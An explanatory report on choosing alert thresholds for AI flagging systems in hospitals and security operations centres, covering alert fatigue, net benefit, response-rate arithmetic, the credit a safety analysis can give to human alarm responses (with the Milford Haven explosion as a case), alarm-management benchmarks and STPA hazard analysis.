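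| Events with an alert in the previous 24 hours | Alerts per day in a 100-bed unit | Alerts per event caught | Extra alerts per extra event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3 | 9 | – |
| 66% | 10 | 18 | 30 |
| 80% | 20 | 30 | 85 |

A unit willing to check 50 alerts to catch one event could choose the threshold that catches 80% of events, since it averages 30 alerts per event caught. By the cost-based rule, it should stop near 66%, because catching each additional event beyond that requires checking about 85 more alerts. Even so, 20 alerts a day may be manageable in a unit of that size, and the events included cardiac arrests.

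The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) points out that the link between the threshold and the costs holds under perfect calibration, meaning that the event occurs in 5% of the cases the model scores at 5%, and so on. If a model's scores are double the true risks, a hospital that sets the threshold at 4% will alert on patients whose true risk is 2%.

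### Net benefit

Decision curve analysis uses the same trade-off to compare models and thresholds. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* credits the method to Vickers and Elkin, who introduced it in 2006, and gives the formula for net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

The first term is the share of all patients who get a true alert. The second is the share who get a false one, multiplied by a weight w. If t is the lowest probability at which someone would want to act, w is t / (1 − t), which equals c / B. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who took the total profit from true positives and subtracted the total loss from false ones. Dividing that difference by the profit from one true positive gives net benefit. A hospital therefore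 has to judge only how many false alerts a true one is worth, without assigning a separate value to either.

The next table gives each threshold's net benefit for all 10,000 patients, measured in true alerts. Raising no alerts has a net benefit of zero.

| Lowest probability worth acting on | False alerts worth one true alert | Low threshold | High threshold | Alert on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
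| 2% | 49 | 130 | 110 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 83 | 94 | −316 |
| 10% | 9 | −3 | 66 | −889 |

The low threshold is better for someone who would check 50 patients to find one, but slightly worse than switching the system off for someone who would check only ten. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) explains that analysts plot net benefit over a range of values because clinicians and patients may disagree about this number. In a standard decision curve, the system's cut-off changes with t, whereas the table keeps both cut-offs fixed and changes only the weight.

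Net benefit counts every true alert as a full success and every false alert as a full harm, as though staff answered them all. If staff answer the same share of alerts at every threshold, net benefit shrinks by the same proportion at each, and the ranking of thresholds stays the same. The ranking can change if staff answer a smaller share when more alerts are false. The formula also weights the first and the thousandth false alert of the week equally, although a tired nurse may find the thousandth much more of a burden.

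### When the response depends on the threshold

Assume that staff answer 40% of alerts at the low threshold and 70% at the high one. These response rates are assumptions chosen to illustrate the calculation, and no study measured them. The number of patients staff reach is the number of true alerts multiplied by the response rate:

- Low threshold: 160 × 40% = 64
- High threshold: 120 × 70% = 84

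The less sensitive setting reaches 20 more patients. It also takes less work, because staff make about 427 checks instead of 652.

Staff reach fewer patients at the low threshold because they leave unanswered some alerts they would otherwise have answered. They reach 84 of the 120 patients flagged at the high threshold, but only 48 of those patients when the threshold is low. The 16 they reach among the 40 newly flagged patients don't make up for the 36 they no longer reach. The cost-based rule leaves out this loss because it is applied to each alert separately, as if raising one had no effect on how staff treat the others.

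The low threshold reaches more patients only if

160 × response at the low threshold > 120 × response at the high threshold

so its response rate must be more than 75% of the other's. If staff answer 70% of alerts at the high threshold, they must answer more than 52.5% at the low one. The 75% is simply the ratio of the two sensitivities, 60% to 80%. It becomes stricter if the hospital counts the work too. When one true alert is worth 49 false ones, the net benefits before any adjustment are 130 and 110, and the low threshold needs at least 85% of the other's response rate.

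This calculation assumes that staff are equally likely to answer true and false alerts, which is probably too pessimistic. Suppose they still answer 40% of all alerts at the low threshold, but can recognize true alerts well enough to answer 60% of them. They would then reach 96 patients, more than at the high threshold. A hospital should therefore compare how often staff answer true alerts, not how often they override alerts overall.

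The evidence that false alerts make people less likely to respond is mixed, so the high threshold isn't automatically better. No study seems to have chosen a threshold using response rates measured at several settings. The ward-switching trial suggested earlier could provide the data for that choice if investigators also counted how many deteriorating patients staff reached under each threshold.

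### Fitting alerts to capacity

Staff may also have time to check only a fixed number of alerts, however much they trust them. If they can check 500 and have no way to tell which are most likely to be true, they will find about 98 deteriorating patients at the high threshold and 49 at the low one. The low threshold finds more of these patients only if staff can check more than about 1,220 alerts.

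If the software sorts alerts by score, though, staff who start at the top and work down lose nothing from a lower threshold, because the extra alerts are at the bottom of the list. Sorting suits a security queue better than it suits pop-up alerts.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out the best threshold when capacity is limited and people respond imperfectly. In their model, flagged people are more likely to ask for a service, some unflagged people ask anyway, and places are given out at random if there are too many requests. Flagging too few people leaves places empty, while flagging too many means that people who don't need the service take places from those who do.

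In one of their examples, 100 people compete for 20 places. Each has a 10% chance of asking for a place if unflagged and a 60% chance if flagged. Flagging the top 20 people produces 20 requests on average, which matches the number of places. Flagging the top 30 produces 25, so some people miss out, but the result is slightly better because flagged people take a larger share of the places. Based on the example's numbers, the expected number of places that go to people who need them rises only from 14.0 to 14.2.

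Chan and colleagues then simulated sepsis alerts with records from eight New York hospitals. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients in a shift and can check only some of them. Under their formula, if the assistant can check fewer than about 28 patients, the hospital should flag the 16 with the highest scores on Epic's model. If the assistant can check 60, the hospital should flag 80. Thresholds that always flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than the best threshold.

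The choice of model also depended on capacity. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.806 for a model the researchers trained. But when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the researchers' model found 13% more cases on average, because it performed better at the thresholds relevant to that capacity.

The simulation is a good argument for changing the threshold when staffing changes, but it is little help with alert fatigue, because it assumes the assistant has a 60% chance of checking a flagged patient whether the hospital flags 16 patients or 80. A clinician who worked with the researchers supplied that figure and the 10% for unflagged patients, and nobody measured either. The model also assumes that extra checks have no downside until capacity runs out, so with enough staff its best threshold flags everyone. A hospital where the assistant has other useful work,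 or grows less responsive as alerts increase, should flag fewer patients than the formula gives.

A security operations centre can monitor capacity by tracking the share of alerts on which analysts never reach a decision, which Ndichu and colleagues call the uninvestigated rate. They propose that each centre set its own limit and treat a higher rate as one sign of alert fatigue. The rate helps spot a backlog, but a manager can always lower it by raising the alert threshold. Attacks that no longer set off an alert are then not counted, so the centre also needs an estimate of sensitivity.

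### Silencing repeat alerts

Silencing repeat alerts for a set period after each alert reduces the alert burden without changing the threshold. If software scores a patient every hour and the score stays high all day, staff could receive 24 alerts. With a 12-hour silence after each alert, they would receive two. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* reports that even a four-hour silence greatly reduced repeat alerts in intensive care.

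Silencing can also suppress a true alert that follows a false one, as probably happened with Epic's model in the Boston-area study. With an eight-hour silence, a patient whose pain sets off a false alert at 8 a.m. could develop sepsis at noon without another alert until 4 p.m. A hospital could reduce this risk by ending the silence when the score rises sharply or a worrying lab result comes in. It could also use a long silence only after someone has examined the patient, and a short one after someone has closed the alert unread.

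Silencing also makes sensitivity harder to interpret. Mehta and colleagues counted an event as caught if the patient had any alert in the previous 24 hours. If a nurse dismissed an alert 20 hours before a cardiac arrest, the arrest would still count as caught, although the alert may have had nothing to do with it.

PPV can fall when silencing works as intended. If ten patients with sepsis each set off eight alerts and 40 patients without it each set off two, half of the 160 alerts are true. If silencing leaves one alert per patient, staff receive only 50 alerts and are still alerted to every patient with sepsis, but the PPV drops to 20%. Hospitals should therefore compare PPVs only when the silencing periods are the same.

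Counting each admission once, by contrast, hides repeat alerts during the same admission. Mehta and colleagues compared their model with the unit's older rule-based tool at thresholds where both caught 38% of events. The older tool flagged 9.4 admissions for each one with an event and the model flagged 6.0, but the older tool raised more than three times as many alerts per day.

### Tiers and different recipients

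A hospital can use more than one threshold. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a traffic-light system with a red threshold of 80, chosen to minimize unnecessary alerts, and an amber threshold of 50.

Staff can use tiers to see which alerts are most likely to be true, provided that alerts with higher scores are true more often. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) found this pattern in software that flagged unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. Experts judged 222 of the software's alerts. The share they considered useful ranged from 25% to 66% and was highest for the most unusual decisions.

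With the two thresholds in the worked example, a hospital would have 610 red alerts, of which 120 are true, and 1,020 amber alerts, of which 40 are true. If staff answered 70% of red alerts and 20% of amber ones, they would reach 84 + 8 = 92 patients, which is better than either threshold alone. But the amber alerts add only eight patients, and that gain would disappear if they made staff less attentive to red alerts and the response fell from 70% to 63%. Amber alerts are therefore safer on a list than in a pop-up.

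Amber alerts can also make the system look more sensitive than it is. A hospital might report that it flags 80% of deteriorating patients, when a quarter of the flagged patients appear only on an amber list that hardly anyone opens.

Another option is to give different people different thresholds. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes pop-ups, dashboards, ranked worklists and messages to particular teams, and one model could feed several of these. For example, a nurse whose job is to review alerts could receive all 1,630 from the low threshold and pass on the worrying ones. If the nurse passed on 90% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones, doctors would receive 144 true alerts and 294 false ones, which is more true alerts and fewer false ones than they would get from the high threshold.

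The doctors' PPV of 33% would look impressive, but it would not account for the nurse's 1,630 reviews, any delay, or the 16 true alerts the nurse wrongly closed. The hospital would have to record the nurse's work and mistakes to know whether the arrangement was worthwhile.

### Who should choose

The vendor knows the model best, but it can't know how many staff a ward has or what else they have to do. Its incentives are also a problem, because a missed death may damage its reputation more than a thousand false alerts. Developers have a similar problem when they compete on a standard measure. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes one sepsis competition that rewarded early detection and deducted points for false alarms, and another that ranked models by sensitivity at a fixed maximum false positive rate. Both measures include a judgement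 about how many false alarms are acceptable, but neither accounts for a particular hospital's staffing.

Individual users know how busy they are and which alerts help them. But if each doctor could set a personal threshold, some might raise it to save time while putting their patients at greater risk, and a patient's protection might depend on who was on duty.

The institution is in the best position to choose the threshold, because it is responsible for both the patients and the staffing and can measure the base rate and how staff respond, but it needs the people who will answer the alerts to take part. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a practical method in which developers give the clinical team a table with the number of alerts, PPV and sensitivity at several thresholds, and the team chooses one that it considers accurate enough and feasible. The table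 would be more useful if it also included the response rate and the number of patients that staff actually reach.

Some of the standard options in these tables contain hidden value judgements. For example, the roadmap mentions Youden's index, which picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. A team that uses it at a 2% base rate is implicitly treating one true alert as worth 49 false ones. At a 1% base rate, the team is treating one true alert as worth 99 false ones, even if nothing else about the patients or the staff's time has changed.

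### When the base rate changes

Suppose the number of deteriorating patients in the example falls from 200 to 100, perhaps because the hospital starts monitoring healthier wards, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. At the low threshold, the system raises 80 true alerts and 1,485 false ones. The PPV falls from 9.8% to 5.1%, but the total number of alerts falls only from 1,630 to 1,565. Staff who track only the total would therefore not notice that each alert is about half as likely to be correct.

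The best threshold could change too. If a hospital will accept up to 30 false alerts for each extra true one, the low threshold is better at a 2% base rate, where it adds 24.5 false alerts per extra true one. At 1% it adds 49.5, so the hospital should switch to the high threshold. The hospital can keep a threshold set as a probability if developers recalibrate the model to the new base rate, but it usually has to change one set as a raw score. This may be one reason why hospitals needed such different scores on Epic's model to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

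Accuracy can change at the same time. In the 2026 evaluation study, researchers trained a sepsis model on American intensive care records and applied it unchanged to patients in Berlin, where its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Decision curves showed a modest net benefit at low thresholds in the American data and little in Berlin, and no choice of threshold could have made up for the lost accuracy.

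A hospital should recheck the threshold at regular intervals and whenever it adds wards, updates the model, changes how it defines the event or loses staff. Reviewers can estimate the positive predictive value by judging a sample of recent alerts. They can estimate sensitivity by counting how many of the patients who deteriorated the system had flagged in time, including those whose alerts nobody answered.

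## Whether a safety analysis may count the response to an alert as a safeguard

A safety analysis may count a person's response to an alert as a safeguard if there is good evidence that the person usually responds in time and that the response prevents the harm. Chemical plants and refineries do this for control-room alarms, but they limit how much protection an analyst can claim. The sepsis alerts from Epic and TREWS would not qualify for the usual credit, because at the thresholds studied both models missed more than a tenth of cases, even before counting any failures in the human response.

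### What a person adds, and when the response fails

The argument for counting the response is that a person can tell a false alarm from a true one. Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026), a consultancy paper, argues that an operator who recognizes a false alarm can prevent an unnecessary plant shutdown. Many companies won't count human responses because people make mistakes, but the paper points out that automatic systems fail too. The argument also applies to hospitals. If software gave antibiotics to every patient it flagged in the hospital example, 98 of every 114 treatments would be unnecessary, and a doctor who examined the patients first could prevent most of them.

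People can also respond quickly when an alarm is rare and its meaning is clear. Nurses in the Philadelphia study answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms much faster than other alarms.

The argument against counting the response as a safeguard is that it may be least reliable when it is most needed. One fault in a plant can disturb many measurements and set off dozens of alarms together. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a British engineering institution, warns that alarms are most useful during such an upset, and that this is also when most alarm systems fail.

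An average response rate can hide how often operators miss alarms during dangerous events. Suppose operators miss 1% of alarms in normal running and 90% during a flood of alarms, and 5% of alarms come during floods. They then miss only about 5% of alarms overall. But if half of the dangerous events happen during floods, they will miss about 45% of the alarms that could have prevented an accident. A hospital or a security operations center could make the same mistake by measuring responses mainly on quiet days.

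### How much credit an alarm response can earn

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a form of hazard analysis, to check whether a plant has enough safeguards. They estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, then multiply by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the probability that the safeguard fails when it is needed.

For example, a tank might start to overfill once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year. If operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off valve fails one time in 100, the tank overflows

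0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year

or once in 10,000 years. If the operators really fail 66% of the time, it overflows about once in 1,500 years. The plant would then be more than six times as dangerous as its safety analysis implies.

A safeguard with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 counts as one "credit", which lowers the expected frequency of harm tenfold. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator's action and 0.01 as the best. The alarm equipment must also be reliable enough to support the figure.

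An alarm response normally has to meet four conditions before it earns any credit:

- Specific: the alarm concerns a particular hazard, and the operator knows what to do about it.
- Independent: the response doesn't rely on the equipment or person whose failure started the event, or on another safeguard in the same calculation.
- Dependable: the operator has enough time, and succeeds often enough to justify the claimed PFD.
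- Auditable: the plant can use records and tests to check that the response works.

Time is often the easiest condition to check. If an alarm sounds 20 minutes before a tank overflows, and the operator needs two minutes to notice it, eight to find the cause and seven to close a valve by hand, the operator has three minutes to spare. If the operator must first spend five minutes dealing with another alarm, the tank overflows. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that estimates these times and adjusts for conditions that affect the operator's performance. The tool tests whether a response qualifies for one credit. It can indicate that more may be possible, but it does not cover two full credits.

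An alarm needs stricter management if the safety analysis claims a larger risk reduction for it. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* suggests separate classes for alarms that reduce risk by a factor of up to ten and those that reduce it further. Both classes are "highly managed", unlike ordinary alarms about equipment reliability or product quality. The safety function includes the sensor, the alarm display and the operator's response, so a plant can't justify the claimed risk reduction by testing only the sensor.

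Plants don't always follow these rules. Digital Refining's *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, a vendor's white paper, says that some plants assume unrealistic failure probabilities for operators, especially where there are more alarms than people can manage. The vendor has an interest in finding such problems, but the criticism is plausible because an analyst can enter a failure probability of 0.1 without visiting the control room.

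### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators spent about five hours trying to bring the plant back under control. During that time, liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid reached the flare system, where a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. The accident injured 26 people.

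HSE's full investigation report, published in 1997, found that the two operators had 275 alarms to recognise, acknowledge and act on in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Even at ten seconds each, reading and acknowledging the alarms would have taken 46 minutes of work, and the operators had about 21 minutes between them.

The alarm priorities didn't help operators choose which alarms to attend to. Of the 2,040 alarms in the system, 87% were high priority, so an operator who attended only to those would still have had far too many.

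Alarms were only part of the problem. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary, also attributes the accident to poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. If there had been fewer alarms, the valve indication might still have misled the operators, but they would have had more time to notice that the other readings contradicted it.

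The accident is better evidence of overload than of desensitisation, because the operators could not have dealt with 275 alarms in that time even if they had trusted every one. The accident also shows why a credit of 0.1 can be misleading, because the disturbance that required the operators to respond also set off the alarms that hindered them.

### Deciding which alarms should exist

Process plants try to prevent this through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews each existing or proposed alarm, decides whether it should exist and records the reason. Three documents guide the work:

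- ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), also called ISA-18.2, is the American standard. ISA, the International Society of Automation, has begun work on a new revision.
- IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, is the international standard adapted from ISA-18.2. The International Electrotechnical Commission describes the technical changes in this second edition as minor.
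- EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), or EEMUA 191, is a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that this fourth edition brings its terminology into line with the standards.

As IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) explains, IEC 62682 sets requirements that a plant can comply with, while EEMUA 191 only gives advice. The IEC definition of an alarm includes the need for a timely response. A message that requires no response is therefore not an alarm, and EEMUA treats alerts, events and prompts as separate categories. (Most of the alerts discussed so far would count as alarms in this sense, because somebody is supposed to act on them.)

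The team starts from an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what alarms are for and how to rank them. For each alarm, it asks what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do and how long that would take. It then sets the alarm's threshold and priority, or removes the alarm. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* gives two tests for every alarm: it should have a defined response, and it should sound early enough for the operator to carry that response out.

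A sepsis pop-up for a patient already on antibiotics would probably fail the first test, because it prompts the doctor to do something already done. The hospital could remove it without arguing about whether the model's prediction was correct.

Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so the IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant with acceptable performance start with "bad actors", the alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If that isn't enough, or the priorities are badly wrong, the plant should review the whole list. The team can estimate the effect of a change by applying it to the alarms of the past month or year. A hospital could do the same with its alert log, although the log can't show how staff would have responded to fewer alerts.

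The table gives the main benchmarks that IChemE Safety Centre collected from the three documents:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 2.5% |
| Alarms still active after about 24 hours | under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
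| Split between low, medium and high priority | about 80%, 15% and 5% | – |

A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The EEMUA figures are from its 2013 edition, so a plant should check them against the current one. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* says that many hazardous sites would struggle to meet EEMUA's benchmarks, and describes an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 118 every ten minutes. At Milford Haven the final rate was about 257 every ten minutes.

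The target of one alarm every ten minutes assumes that an operator needs that long to assess the problem, act and see the process recover. Some of this is waiting time, but the target still leaves little spare time. If alarms arrive independently at that average rate, about 26% of ten-minute periods will contain two or more, so the target is better treated as an upper limit than as a comfortable workload.

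Hospitals shouldn't copy these numbers directly. The IChemE Safety Centre says they are for large plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to adjust them. A nurse who has to walk to a bedside can probably handle fewer alarms than an operator at a console. Even so, the comparison is worrying. In the first Philadelphia study, nurses in the most exposed group had each had at least 80 non-actionable alarms from one patient in two hours, or nearly seven every ten minutes.

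A low alarm rate doesn't prove that the response works, because a plant could meet every benchmark by deleting useful alarms. The benchmarks show whether people have a reasonable chance to respond, but the plant still has to test whether they do.

### The calculation for an AI alert

An AI alert prevents harm only if four things happen in order. The software flags the event, the alert reaches someone who can act, that person responds in time, and the response works. Multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that the safeguard succeeds. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular product:

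| Step | Probability, given that the previous step succeeded | Events remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system flags the event (sensitivity) | 0.8 | 800 |
| The alert reaches the right person | 0.95 | 760 |
| The person responds in time | 0.5 | 380 |
| The response prevents the harm | 0.9 | 342 |

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.342

The safeguard fails about 66% of the time, but an analyst who gave it the usual credit would assume that it failed 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 events, the analyst would expect 100 harms, but the hospital would have 658.

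Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. The 0.5 is the share of delivered true alerts that staff answer in time, not the response rate for all alerts. If staff answered 60% of the true alerts, the safeguard would succeed 41% of the time. The 0.9 also has to come from patients whose alerts staff answered in time. General success rates for sepsis treatment could be misleading, because the patients whose alerts were answered may be easier or harder to treat than average.

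With a sensitivity of 0.8, the safeguard fails at least 20% of the time, even if every alert arrives and every response is perfect. To fail only 10% of the time, all four probabilities would have to average about 0.97. The usual credit is easier to justify for an alarm on a simple measurement, such as the level in a tank, because a working sensor will nearly always detect that the tank is too full. A model that predicts sepsis has to infer it from signs that many patients without sepsis also have.

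In this example, improving the response would help more than improving the model. Raising timely responses from 50% to 90% would increase the safeguard's success rate from 34% to 62%, while raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% would increase it only to 41%. If the higher sensitivity came from a lower threshold, and the extra false alerts reduced timely responses to 40%, the success rate would be 32%, slightly below the original 34%.

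A hospital needs its own measurements. Clinicians evaluated 73% of TREWS alerts within three hours, and using that figure in place of 0.5 would give a success rate of about 50%. But the 73% includes false alerts and counts evaluations rather than treatments. The hospital must also define "in time", since sepsis has no fixed deadline like the moment a tank overflows.

A safeguard that fails about 66% of the time may still be worth having, because it prevents 342 of every 1,000 harms that nothing else would have prevented. Its risk reduction factor, 1 divided by the PFD, is about 1.5, compared with 10 for one credit. The mistake is to count on it to reduce harm tenfold and therefore leave out another safeguard.

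### Two tools that share one clinician

A hospital might try to make up for a weak alert by buying a second tool for the same condition. If each tool fails 66% of the time and the failures are independent, both will fail about 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), so the two tools together would appear to prevent about 56% of harms.

This is too optimistic if both alerts go to the same clinician. Suppose she is too busy to answer any alert half of the time, and answers all of them the rest of the time. Each tool gets an alert to her in 76% of events (0.8 × 0.95). If the tools miss events independently, at least one alert reaches her in about 94% of events. She answers in half of those, and her response works 90% of the time:

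0.94 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.42

The second tool raises the success rate from 34% to 42%, about a third of the gain predicted in the first calculation, because a second alert doesn't help when the clinician has no time to answer the first.

The second tool also adds to her work. If the extra alerts reduce her timely responses from 50% to 40%, the success rate falls back to 34%. The hospital would then have bought a second system and doubled, or nearly doubled, the number of alerts without protecting any more patients. A tool for a different condition could do more harm, because it would add to her work without detecting any of the events that the first tool missed.

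These response rates are also invented, but the mechanism has some support. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) lists parallel tasks among the distractions that can make a safeguard fail, and says people responding to alarms almost always have other tasks. The warfarin chart review by Miller and colleagues also linked inappropriate overrides to competing alerts. Neither source directly tested two AI tools on one ward.

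Tools can share other weaknesses. Two sepsis models that read the same laboratory results will both be impaired if the results are late, and two detectors in a SOC may both fail to detect an attacker who switches off logging. An alert may also depend on the safeguard it is supposed to back up. If a nurse has no time to record a patient's vital signs, she may miss that the patient is deteriorating, and the model has no new measurements to detect it from.

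Sending the second tool's alerts to someone else, such as a remote nurse who reviews them full time, removes one shared weakness. The hospital would still have to check that the nurse doesn't simply phone the same busy doctor.

### Where an alert ranks among risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, tells manufacturers to consider risk controls in this order:

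1. Inherently safe design and manufacture.
2. Protective measures in the device or the manufacturing process.
3. Information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users.

For an infusion pump, the first might be a mechanism that physically can't deliver a fatal dose, the second an automatic cut-off, and the third a warning in the manual. The order makes sense because a warning works only if somebody notices, understands and follows it.

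An alert is hard to place on this list. Manufacturers often class an alarm built into a device, such as one that sounds when a ventilator tube comes loose, as a protective measure, which ranks above a written warning. But the alarm protects the patient only if someone responds, so an analyst can infer little about its PFD from its place on the list and has to estimate it separately.

If a product's only output is an alert, the manufacturer can't make it safe by adding more warnings. A message telling doctors not to ignore sepsis alerts would depend on the same attention that doctors already fail to give the alerts. The manufacturer should first change the design, for example by removing alerts for patients already on treatment or by choosing a threshold that produces a manageable number of alerts. It should then add protective measures. For example, the software could detect that its data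 feed has stopped, or pass an unanswered alert to a second person. Training and instructions can then address the remaining risks.

Passing unanswered alerts to a second nurse can help a lot, but it also sends that nurse many false alerts. If the second nurse answers half of the alerts that the first person missed, timely responses in the worked example rise from 50% to 75%, and the safeguard succeeds 51% of the time. In the hospital example with 114 alerts, the second nurse would receive about 57, of which only about eight would be true.

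Automatic treatment would remove the need for a response, but it would be dangerous when most alerts are false. Software could safely automate smaller steps, such as scheduling an extra set of observations or calling the emergency team, as the system at Samsung Medical Center does. This removes one person's decision but gives other staff more to do.

The manufacturer can measure sensitivity, but it can't know how often staff on a particular ward will respond in time. The hospital has to supply that figure, along with the delivery rate and the effect of the response. Until the hospital has these figures, it should not count the response to the alert as a safeguard in its safety analysis, and it should make sure its other safeguards, such as regular observations by nurses, are sufficient on their own.

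## How to include alert burden in the hazard analysis of an AI flagging system

A hazard analysis, which is a structured search for the ways a system can cause harm, should list excessive alerts as a separate hazard and set a testable limit on them. Analysts who examine one product at a time will usually miss this hazard, because four extra alerts a shift from any one product look harmless.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, suits this problem well. Older methods mainly look for parts that fail. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that STPA also covers harm from interactions between parts that work correctly. Alert fatigue can cause such harm. A model may flag patients exactly as its developers intended, and a nurse may respond sensibly to what she sees, yet a deteriorating patient can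 still go untreated.

### Working a deterioration alert through STPA

The deterioration alert in the hospital example goes off 114 times per 1,000 patient-days, and 16 of those alerts are true. Suppose the alerts go to ward nurses, who assess the patient and call a doctor if necessary.

An analyst first lists the losses, meaning the outcomes that patients, staff or the hospital want to avoid. The main loss here is a patient's death or serious injury, and another is staff burnout. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions:

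- H1: A patient is deteriorating and nobody has assessed them in time.
- H2: A nurse has more alerts than she can assess alongside her other work.

H2 can be fatal if a patient deteriorates while it lasts, but otherwise it may harm nobody. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint: staff must assess deteriorating patients within, say, 30 minutes, and no nurse may receive more alerts than she has time to assess.

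Next, the analyst draws the control loop, a diagram of who acts on what and what feedback they get. A hospital committee sets the alert threshold and can switch the alert off. The software sends alerts to the nurse, and the nurse assesses the patient. As feedback, the patient's vital signs reach both the nurse and the software, and the nurse's responses to alerts should reach the committee. If nobody collects those responses, the committee can't tell whether its threshold works.

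The analyst then considers how each action could be unsafe, using STPA's four categories: the action is missing, taking it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| Unsafe action | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert absent | The software stays silent about a deteriorating patient | The nurse takes the silence as reassurance |
| Alert unneeded | The software flags a stable patient | The nurse loses time and expects less of the next alert |
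| Alert late | The software flags a patient after the nurse has called the emergency team | The alert interrupts the treatment it was meant to start |
| Alert repeated | The software keeps alerting after the nurse has assessed the patient | The nurse starts closing alerts for this patient unread |
| Assessment absent | The nurse closes a true alert after many false ones | The patient goes untreated |

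Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. For the dismissed true alert, the three explanations of alert fatigue suggest different causes and different remedies:

- The nurse no longer believes the alerts, because about six in seven have been false. The hospital could set a minimum PPV.
- She thinks she knows the cause, because the software flagged the same patient twice that morning after physiotherapy. The alert could show what has changed since her last assessment.
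- She has two other alerts open and no time for a third. The hospital could limit the total or send the alert to a colleague.

The analyst should also follow what happens after the dismissal. Suppose the software records the closed alert as "acknowledged" and silences further alerts for eight hours. A doctor on the evening round takes this to mean that the nurse examined the patient. The software, the nurse and the doctor have all behaved as the hospital might expect, but nobody has assessed the patient and no further alert will appear until the eight hours are over. The hospital could prevent this by recording the closing of an alert separately from an assessment of the patient.

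### What published analyses found and left out

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. They identified 12 unsafe actions in its clinical use, including false, late and missing alarms and "too many alerts". In one scenario, frequent false or low-value alarms lead clinicians to ignore or disable alerts and so miss true ones. They also noted that the model's place in the control loop depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the model, it only informs them, but if they have to use it, it partly controls what they do.

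Rismani and colleagues didn't say how many alerts would be too many, and they left safety requirements for later work. They also left nurses out of the diagram for simplicity. The model was still running silently for research, so they couldn't check the scenario against responses to real alerts.

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) analysed the decision-support software of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which uses fixed rules. The unsafe actions they list include irrelevant alerts, several alerts at once, and alerts that stay suppressed after the patient's condition has changed. In their scenarios, clinicians dismiss alerts out of habit to get their work done, lose trust after faulty rule updates, or overlook a serious warning because it looks like a trivial one.

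This is a more detailed account of alert fatigue, but it came partly from interviews, and the analysts didn't measure how often any of it happened. They left the time limits for late alerts as "TBD" and set no maximum for the total number of alerts. Thomas and Leveson, who developed STPA, were on the team, so the study isn't an independent test of the method.

An STPA analysis can also leave out alert burden entirely. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists five hazards of AI-assisted diagnosis, including too much and too little trust in the software, but not the number of outputs a clinician has to check. Leaving that out may be reasonable for a tool that a doctor consults about one patient at a time, but it would be a serious omission for a system that interrupts people.

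### The feedback designers need

At the VA, nobody was responsible for checking whether the alerts worked. Three or four people maintained about 4,000 rules, and they usually learned that a rule had broken only when a clinician reported it. Detailed logs disappeared after 30 days, so the team struggled to diagnose older problems.

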